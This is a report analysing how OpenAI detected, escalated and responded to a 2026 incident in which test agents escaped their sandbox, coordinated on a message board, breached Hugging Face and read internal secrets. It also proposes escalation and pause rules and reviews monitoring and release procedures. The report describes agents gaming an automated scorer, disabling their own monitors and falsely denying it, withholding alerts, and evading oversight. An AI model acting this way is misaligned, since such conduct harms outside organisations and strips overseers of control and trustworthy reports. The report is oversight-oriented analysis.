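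On 19 July, unlike on 27 June, responders decided to stop the test. The same monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, they again traced the activity to ExploitGym, and by 17:37 they had begun stopping the runs. They did not yet know that Hugging Face was involved, but agents had by then taken control of a cluster of OpenAI's own machines, which was harder to mistake for expected test behaviour. OpenAI could therefore begin stopping the runs within six hours of an alert once its responders thought the situation serious enough. It probably had the power to stop a run on 27 June too, but it had no rule telling staff when to use it. OpenAI has since promised to write such rules and to clarify who can pause work.

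### 5 to 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory went down. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They opened a security incident, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

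This was a quick and conscientious software repair, but it did not address why the agents kept looking for a way out or how they had been helping one another. The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt system came online, and had a new message board that afternoon.

OpenAI admits that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July, although its responders had found the message board on 27 June, eight days earlier. This admission covers only the leaders of incident response, not the executives above them. OpenAI also does not say in the report whether the safety committee of its board of directors had heard anything before the breach.

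OpenAI's earlier account is hard to reconcile with this. At the Black Hat security conference in August, two of its staff said that colleagues had shut down the message board in early July, according to Eastland. Willison's timeline of the talk also lists OpenAI's deletion of the messages. One possible explanation is that staff removed the board along with the compromised system without telling their leaders what it was, or without realising it themselves. If so, OpenAI removed the best evidence of the problem just when its leaders most needed to hear about it.

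OpenAI has not said who approved restarting the tests on 7 July, after two days switched off. Three facts were relevant to that decision: agents had got online in May, they had been cooperating in June, and they had just taken over a system that many runs shared. People at OpenAI knew each of these facts, but no published evidence shows that any one person knew all three. Anyone who did would have had good reason to keep the tests off for longer.

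### 16 to 20 July

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI's responders were investigating what they took to be a separate attack on the company's internal systems. Meanwhile, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the next warning. One person told Reuters that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests of the models, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. Reuters could not establish whether those cases were related to the July breach.

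OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, partly by luck. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had stolen them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

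Reuters' sources said the two companies first discussed the hack on or around 20 July, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of contacting Hugging Face on 17 July. Both may be right if OpenAI first asked about its data as a customer and the companies discussed who carried out the attack later. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were.

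The breach therefore went unrecognised for nine days after it began, including four days after Hugging Face made it public. The delay allowed the same test to keep running, and by 19 July the agents were doing serious damage inside OpenAI. It did not prolong the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended on 13 July.

### Warnings that did reach executives

At least one warning did reach OpenAI's top executives. Months before the breach, two employees emailed them to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

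The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages, so the evidence is stronger than a recollection. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took any concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. His published reply does not address the emails.

Employees also told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. Sam Altman was not closely involved. So responders could have told Brockman or Stuckey about the message board, even if no written rule required them to.

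The emails were about monitoring in general, while the responders in May and June had seen what particular agents did. An executive can put off a general complaint about monitoring until after a launch, but that would have been much harder if the complaint had come with a log of agents helping one another get onto the internet. On the public record, the executives received the complaint but not the responders' evidence.

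These failures need different remedies. Clear rules for passing warnings upwards might have brought the message board to the attention of Stuckey or Brockman, but they would not have changed the mind of an executive who had already heard that monitoring was inadequate and put the release date first.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Engineers had found seals damaged by hot gas on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they studied the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and used it as a baseline for the next flight. Vaughan found that they had mostly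 followed the rules, and that formal reviews had gradually led people to accept damage they would have found unacceptable at the start.

This explains what happened at OpenAI only if staff saw the agents behave in ways they didn't expect, knowingly accepted it, and then took the lack of harm as a reason to accept the next unexpected behavior.

If staff patch each sandbox escape and move on, they may start to treat escapes as routine maintenance, and some of the record is consistent with this. The on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using Artifactory in an unplanned way, and they accepted it. The Decoder reported that an anonymous OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them". David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he left, has said the company fixes safety problems only once they emerge,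 according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

But nothing public shows that the responders of 27 June knew about the episode in May, let alone that they were reassured by it. Staff can't come to see a behaviour as normal unless they know of earlier cases. If each group met the behaviour as something new, OpenAI had the simpler problem of not passing on knowledge of those cases. The response on 5 July also fits poorly with normalisation, because people who regard a compromise as normal don't usually open a security incident and rebuild the system overnight. Vaughan could follow the engineers' reasoning through memos, launch reviews and the testimony that investigators collected after the Challenger disaster, but OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its on-call decisions.

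Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits better. It describes how an organisation's division of labour can keep people from understanding what is going on, even when nobody is hiding anything. Each specialist sees only part of the problem, reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and the significance of the information gets lost.

OpenAI similarly says that agents can misbehave in ways that do not fit its traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this misbehaviour may take several specialist teams. In the same period, its agents also took over a German wiki. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* reports that they wrote some 18,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. OpenAI later said that such cases "do not look like traditional security incidents". The message board was mainly a matter for the alignment team, which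 checks whether models do what their developers intended, but the alert went to the security team, which looks for break-ins.

This explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, because it spares the leaders blame. It depends heavily on one sentence that OpenAI wrote after the event about what was apparent to them. The internal messages from 27 June to 7 July would show whether the significance of the warnings was lost before it reached the leaders, or whether a leader was told and didn't take it in.

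### How OpenAI handled bad news

In *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004), the sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people use information against each other and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, they ignore the messenger and keep to their own departments. A generative organisation trains people to bring bad news, shares responsibility for it across departments and treats failure as a reason to investigate.

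OpenAI's handling of the emails looks bureaucratic on this scale, since the executives heard the messengers and carried on. The gap between the responders who found the message board and the leaders who didn't know of it looks bureaucratic too. Reports from outside the company could also stall. A researcher at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, told Frenkel and colleagues that his report of a serious flaw sat in OpenAI's official system until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. If a warning gets attention only when the sender knows the right people, one from a junior employee on a night shift may not reach leaders.

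Other evidence on how OpenAI received warnings is mixed. In July, when researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI how they could break into its systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, a response closer to punishing people for reporting a problem. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI has since fired write that until their dismissal they could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They had little reason to flatter the company, which makes their praise for its earlier culture somewhat more credible.

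These accounts are too few to classify OpenAI as a whole, and most come from people with a grievance or a flaw to report. A large company's culture can also be generative among its researchers but bureaucratic between research and security. An anonymous staff survey would be a better test.

Westrum's list of how organisations respond to an anomaly is easier to apply because it concerns what people did rather than what kind of place they worked in. An organisation may suppress or isolate the messenger, or play down the message. It may also fix only the case at hand (a local fix), fix the problem wherever it occurs (a global fix), or hold an inquiry into the causes.

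The repair of 5 and 6 July was a local fix in this sense. OpenAI blocked the routes that the agents had used and removed a shared credential from new research runs, but the agents soon found other routes. OpenAI did not hold anything like an inquiry until after 20 July, when it shut down the models involved, paused some training and searched through millions of old runs for similar behaviour. We can't infer from Westrum's list why the company waited. Staff might have chosen a local fix because they were complacent, were close to a deadline or believed that the software was the whole problem.

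### OpenAI's appeal to hindsight

OpenAI replies that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The point about hindsight is fair for May. Staff at a company that runs huge numbers of agents see a lot of odd behaviour, most of which leads to nothing serious, and anyone who knows what happened later will find the early signs more obvious than they were at the time.

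The defence is weaker for the restart on 7 July. By then agents had already reached the internet, shared techniques and taken control of a system they were supposed to use only for downloading software. Recognising that these events together called for more than a two-day repair did not require foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. The obstacle was that different people knew about different events, and managers can fix that without hindsight. The emails also weaken the defence, because the people who wrote them had questioned the monitoring of tests in advance.

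OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company was judging the monitor on an incident it had already studied closely. Responders also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, found the message board and let the run continue, so a faster alert would have helped only if they had decided differently.

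### What outsiders have examined

METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Their team had six days for the work, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

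Within those limits, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and let them talk to staff. They identified some 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, which corrected a common account of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended.

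METR and Redwood's review of how the agents behaved covers only the week when things went wrong. It starts on 7 July, the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the team that saw agents online in May, the on-call advice of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July. It also stops six days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own models. OpenAI did not ask METR and Redwood to study how its staff had behaved in the six weeks before the review period.

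A group of engineers and researchers released another independent report on 25 September. The findings Frenkel and colleagues relay from it are again about the agents, some of which had tried to message Anthropic's Claude. No outside investigator with access to OpenAI's records appears to have published an account of the earlier decisions. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

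State governments may be the first to learn who received the warnings. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had earlier told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Those documents could show whom the May team told, who received the advice of 27 June and who approved the restart.

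## Setting escalation triggers and the authority to stop a run

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders found agents using a software store as a message board and had to decide for themselves whether this was serious enough to stop the test. An escalation rule settles most of that question in advance, when nobody is tired or short of time. It has six parts: a trigger, a severity level, a deadline, a person to tell, a default action if that person doesn't answer, and a person who may restart the work.

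A good trigger is something responders can check quickly. "An agent reached an internet address outside its approved list" is better than "an agent behaved dangerously", because two people reading the same log will agree on whether it happened. A trigger that requires proof of harm fires too late, since a developer may not learn for weeks what an agent did with a stolen password. Some triggers should also count repeats, because ten agents that each fail once to break into the same system are more worrying than one.

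Some of this is now in voluntary US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October 2026 by the government's standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). It covers "super intelligence" agents, the Trump administration's term for AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Under this definition, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox without instruction has caused an incident even if it harms nobody. The agencies advise developers to agree on severity scores and responses in advance, and to build software that enforces the responses. But they leave severity scores partly to future work, so each developer still has to write its own scale.

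Their definition excludes actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking, for example with instructions hidden on a web page. That distinction may help investigators later, but someone responding to a live incident can't yet know who instructed the agent, so an escalation trigger should cover both cases.

The default action matters because people sleep through alerts and agents work fast. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. OpenAI's timeline of the July breach shows 29 minutes between an agent uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face and agents posting the company's live credentials on their message board.

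### A four-level example

The table below is an illustration for the imaginary developer whose weekly report appears above. It is not any company's policy.

| Level | Trigger | Who must respond | Deadline | If nobody responds | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent breaks a minor limit, such as saving a file in the wrong folder | The team running the agent | Next working day | The safety team takes over the alert | No stop needed |
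| 2 | An agent tries to get past a control and fails | On-call responder | 30 minutes | Software ends that agent's task | The responder, after reading the transcript |
| 3 | An agent gets past a control, contacts agents in other runs or loses its monitor; or five Level 2 events in a week share a cause | On-call responder and head of safety | 15 minutes | Software pauses the whole test or training run | Heads of safety and security, jointly and in writing |
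| 4 | An agent enters another organisation's systems, copies a model out of the company or keeps working after a stop order | On-call responder, heads of safety and security, and chief executive | None: software stops every run of that model at once | The stop stays in place | Chief executive, on written advice from the head of safety |

These triggers also apply during hacking tests, unless the test plan lists the behaviour in advance. Without this rule, responders could dismiss almost any alert from a test like ExploitGym as part of the test.

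Under this table, the unapproved internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May would have been Level 3. But it is easy to write a table that fits last summer's events, so a fairer test is a drill using a scenario that the table's writers haven't seen. The three agencies also recommend drills.

### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

OpenAI announced its new rules on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and added detail in its incident report eight days later. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

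The August rule's main improvement is that staff who receive a top-level page need a reason to let the work continue. On 27 June, the test went on because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

The timing is less impressive because the two half-hours can add up to an hour even when the system meets its goal. In July, that would have been long enough for agents to steal credentials and share them. The time limit also applies only once the monitor flags an event, so there is no deadline for events it misses. For example, Anthropic said that one of its models sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip on 18 July that went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive.

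OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve a model with tools at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach. For Astra, it requires monitoring of every use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which gives managers a reason to want exemptions.

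The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) cited research by Anthropic and others showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions there. The system also checks agents' actions and the model's internal activity, so it might still detect a problem when the written reasoning is misleading.

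### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

Several parts of the rule did not yet exist in August. OpenAI was still building software to end an evaluation if nobody answered a page, and developing a framework of severity levels with a set response for each. It also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an end goal.

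| Part of the rule | August 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alert within 30 minutes | In force, as a goal | The monitor flagged September's internet breach within 15 minutes |
| Round-the-clock page for the worst alerts | In force | A responder began reviewing the September alert three minutes after the flag |
| Pause unless staff can show the alert is false | In force, as an expectation | No published count of how often staff have paused |
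| Automatic stop | In development | In use by November |
| Severity levels with set responses | In development | OpenAI was grading incidents by October, but the response for each grade is unclear |
| Decision rights | Promised | Little public detail on who may approve a restart |

The automatic stop has changed most. In November OpenAI described a central system called Control Room, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must request permission from Control Room before it produces output. Control Room denies the request if somebody has stopped the job. A monitoring model can also trigger the stop. The job's model may keep producing output for up to 35 seconds afterward, because the software stores earlier permissions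 for a short time.

If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it recovers. When The Insider reported on this default, it already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training also now runs without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

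This goes further than the August promise, because a monitor that can order a stop doesn't have to wait for a page to go unanswered. But the 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself and counts from the decision to stop, so it excludes the time it takes to notice a problem.

OpenAI has been vaguer about restarts. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Safety cases, which are used in aviation and nuclear power, are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Whoever approves a restart would have a document to read and sign, but OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them.

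### Whether the new monitor would have caught the July breach

OpenAI later tested its claim that the August monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. Business Today reported that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the test.

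While investigating the incident, OpenAI had improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replayed system included those improvements, it had an advantage that no monitor will have against a new kind of attack. A more convincing test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied, and the results would include the number of false alerts.

Under OpenAI's August rule, responders would still have had to decide whether the 27 June alert was a false positive, a term the August documents don't define. The alert was accurate, but staff let the test continue. If a false positive means only that the event didn't happen, the rule would have required a pause. If the term also covers real events that look harmless, the same staff could still have let the test continue.

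Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. The environments, some of which rewarded cheating, stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *C* be the loss from pausing a run, *L* the loss from missing a real incident, and *p* the probability that an alert is real. Pausing loses *C* whether or not the alert is real. Continuing loses nothing if the alert is false and *L* if it is real, so its expected loss is *pL*. Pausing therefore has the lower expected loss when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

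If a pause costs $50,000 and a missed incident costs $20 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that an alert is real exceeds 0.25%. About 0.8% of the imaginary developer's alerts are real, so ignoring an alert costs $160,000 on average, more than three times the cost of pausing. More than 99% of alerts are false alarms, but a responder who expects a false alarm should still pause.

That result depends heavily on *L*. The imaginary developer's monitor misses about ten unsafe runs a week. If each cost $20 million, the company would lose more than $200 million a week on revenue of $90 million and soon go out of business. Most unsafe runs must therefore cost far less. If one in ten leads to a $20 million disaster and the other nine cost nothing, the average loss is $2 million and the threshold rises to 2.5%. An alert with a 0.8% chance of being real then no longer justifies a pause,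 because the average loss would have to exceed $6.25 million.

Alert fatigue weakens the result further. Pausing for all 1,210 alerts would cost about $60 million a week, two-thirds of the developer's revenue. Long before that, managers would exempt their favourite projects and reviewers would start dismissing alerts out of habit. If each needless pause adds a 1% chance that staff will dismiss the next real alert, it carries a hidden cost of $200,000, four times the visible one. This raises the threshold from 0.25% to about 1.2%.

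Developers can address this problem by checking and grading alerts before deciding whether to pause. After the second check described earlier, fewer than 70 alerts a week remain, and about one in eight is real. Pausing for all of them would cost about $3.4 million a week, which would be worthwhile if the average real incident cost more than about $400,000. Grading also helps because a Level 4 alert signals a much larger loss than a Level 1 alert, so a single threshold will be too high for the worst alerts and too low for the rest.

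*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months and none at the highest level. That is about seven a day, and many came from deliberate tests. Reviewers could read that many carefully, but a low count may also mean that the monitor missed problems.

Besides pausing immediately or doing nothing, responders can investigate for half an hour while the run continues, as OpenAI allows, and pause only if they find a problem. This avoids a needless pause if the investigation gives a clear answer, but allows another half-hour of damage when the alert is real. If an alert has a 0.8% chance of being real and a pause costs $50,000, pausing first is cheaper only if that half-hour would add more than $6.2 million of damage. OpenAI's 30-minute allowance is reasonable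 for an agent that is slowly probing a network, but much harder to defend for one that already has another company's credentials.

Developers may also underestimate *L* because other people bear part of it. TechRadar's contributor counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and found that in about half of them the behaviour reached an outside party. A company that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely. This can happen without bad faith, because the company sees the lost computing time right away but can't see a breach that the pause may have prevented.

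### Anthropic's automatic stop

After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect agents that try to escape a test environment, probe it aggressively or unexpectedly get online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person, whereas OpenAI's August rule allowed the agent to keep working while people investigated.

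Anthropic can do this because each stop ends only one task, which might waste $50 of computing. Even if the loss at stake is only $20,000, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of that loss exceeds 0.25%, so the classifier can be worth having when most of its alarms are false.

But ending one agent's task doesn't stop the other agents it is coordinating with. In July, OpenAI's agents posted stolen credentials where other agents could use them, so those agents could have continued even if the one that found the credentials had been stopped. A developer needs a separate trigger for agents that coordinate across runs, with a response that covers all of those runs. OpenAI's planned severity framework includes this kind of coordination.

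The classifier also covers only part of Anthropic's work. Anthropic added it to internal cyber evaluations and adapted it for riskier training environments, taking care not to reward models for evading it. For most other internal use of agents, Anthropic expanded monitoring that reviews activity afterwards, so it can find an incident but not interrupt it.

This is still a large change from the spring, when Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Its earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, in effect prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own failure two days earlier. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out this timing and noted that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents.

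Anthropic has published more about the conditions for restarting work. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and each of those had to be fixed and pass a new review before it could enter another training run. After the summer's incidents it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some stayed off until staff could check them by hand. These conditions are useful because staff can tell whether they have been met. Anthropic does not say in its announcement who had final authority, or how quickly someone must respond when the classifier raises an alert.

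Similarly, Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run as it happens, and to end the exercise and alert a person if the model goes beyond the agreed scope. Testers should also check the sandbox before every evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved, since agents facing an impossible task often look for a way round it.

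Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to compare. TechRadar's contributor wrote that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. That delay could reflect slow detection, slow escalation or a difficult investigation, so it is weak evidence of what Google's rules required of its staff.

### Who may stop a run and who may restart it

On-call responders should be able to stop a run without asking permission. They see the evidence first, and a company can undo a pause much more easily than it can recover a stolen password. OpenAI's August rules let paged responders end an experiment, but the expectation to pause falls on "those teams". When three teams receive the same page, each may assume another is handling it, so one named person should have the duty to decide whether to pause.

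A nervous junior employee could use this authority to halt a very expensive training run. If a pause costs $1 million rather than $50,000, and a missed incident still costs $20 million, the probability of an incident needed to justify a pause rises from 0.25% to 5%. One compromise is to let the responder pause a large run for up to four hours, after which an executive must decide whether to continue the pause. If the executive doesn't answer, the pause should continue. Managers should also never penalise a responder for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, or responders will soon learn to wait instead of pausing.

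Restarting requires more information than a responder usually has. Someone needs to know about earlier warnings from other teams, check that the repair addresses the cause, and accept the remaining risk. The three US agencies advise developers to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies also recommend a structured risk assessment and say work should start or resume only when leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

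Because executives are also responsible for meeting the launch date, the table above requires written advice from the head of safety at Level 4 and two signatures at Level 3. The restart form should list every related alert from the previous 60 days, including those that staff dismissed. Such a list could have put the warnings from May, June and July on one page before OpenAI's restart on 7 July. Executives who overrule a pause should record their reasons, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told.

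Executives should not approve every restart, because a chief executive who has to sign dozens of forms a week will stop reading them. Responders should handle Level 2, and executives should decide matters that affect more than one run, such as whether to halt a whole class of tests. Executives should also approve changes to the triggers, because the team whose runs keep setting off alerts has the strongest reason to want a higher threshold.

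### When AI agents carry the warnings

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had withheld safety alerts and another had removed its own monitor and denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company had no satisfying explanation and was investigating whether its models tend to avoid oversight.

Whatever the explanation, responders can no longer treat a lack of alerts as evidence that nothing is wrong. Much of OpenAI's warning system relies on models to monitor other models, so if one low in the chain fails, an alert might never reach a person. The company still needs AI monitors because no team of people could read millions of runs, but it also needs a way to detect when those monitors stop working.

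Developers can have each monitor send a regular signal through a system that the agents can't alter, and stop the run if the signal stops. The three agencies likewise recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. Staff can also plant a fake violation every week and check that it reaches a human responder within the deadline. When an agent claims to have left a monitor in place, someone should check the claim against logs that the agent couldn't edit.

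The October cases did not rank in the most critical tiers, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. That ranking is reasonable if it reflects the harm done, but an agent that disables a monitor may also hide what happens next, so the grade should depend on what the monitor was protecting. Losing a monitor on a harmless coding job might require only a quick repair, while losing one on a model with Astra's hacking abilities should stop the run.

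## Deciding whether to release a model or pause work on it

Executives deciding whether to release a model have weeks and extensive test results, while a responder who stops a run has minutes and often a single alert. The executives also face a launch date that much of the company is waiting for. OpenAI has published a procedure for this decision, but its practice is easier to judge from three cases. It released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, released GPT-6 Astra with limits, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

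### OpenAI's release procedure

OpenAI's procedure comes from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The company applies it to every frontier model it plans to release, and to changes in a released model, such as a major new feature, if they make the earlier safety reports out of date. The company's Safety Advisory Group settles borderline cases.

1. Staff measure what the model can do. They run automated tests and compare the scores with levels that OpenAI has set in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. To approximate a determined attacker, they use the strongest settings and tools available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
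2. The SAG reads the report and judges whether the model has reached High or Critical. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.
3. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. They list the ways this particular release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains.
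4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.
6. The SSC can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The SAG considers how reliable the tests are as well as the scores, and OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. This approach is sensible, but it leaves room to argue for a lower risk rating when a model is borderline. The SAG also commits to making its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, which encourages advisers to look for fixes that don't delay the launch. OpenAI uses outside testers only if it thinks the release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

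Anthropic uses reports similar to OpenAI's two, and OpenAI acknowledges the parallel with Anthropic's policy in a footnote. The main difference is that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer both decide, whereas one person's approval is enough at OpenAI. Anthropic also has no standing equivalent of the SAG.

The companies also differ in how they respond to a rival with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's board and the LTBT must approve any risk report that relies on a similar argument about a rival, but OpenAI's rule requires no extra approval.

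### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. It later explained what had gone wrong in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

OpenAI's update had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the user results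 than to the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update did well in the A/B test, which measured users' approval, but that result deserved less weight than it got because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training. The test was also a poor way to detect rare harm. Suppose 50,000 people try a new version and the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 60% to 62%, which is far too large a change to be chance. If the new version encourages one user in 10,000 to stop taking a prescribed medicine, that will happen to about five people in the trial, and some of them may give it a thumbs-up.

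The Preparedness Framework offered little protection here. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had published the current version, which stopped tracking persuasion as a risk because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, so a flattering chatbot fell under its ordinary product launch process.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and on the Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day. The rollback probably cost the company little. The harm to users is much harder to estimate. OpenAI did not say in the post-mortem who made the decision, how many people took part in the A/B test or how many were harmed.

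OpenAI changed its launch rules so that staff must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a release even when the A/B tests look good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try models early. A tester's unease now counts formally, though the published rules don't specify how strong it has to be or who decides if the product team disagrees.

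### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was right to act on a preliminary finding, because confirming the danger first would have meant several more weeks of work under weaker security.

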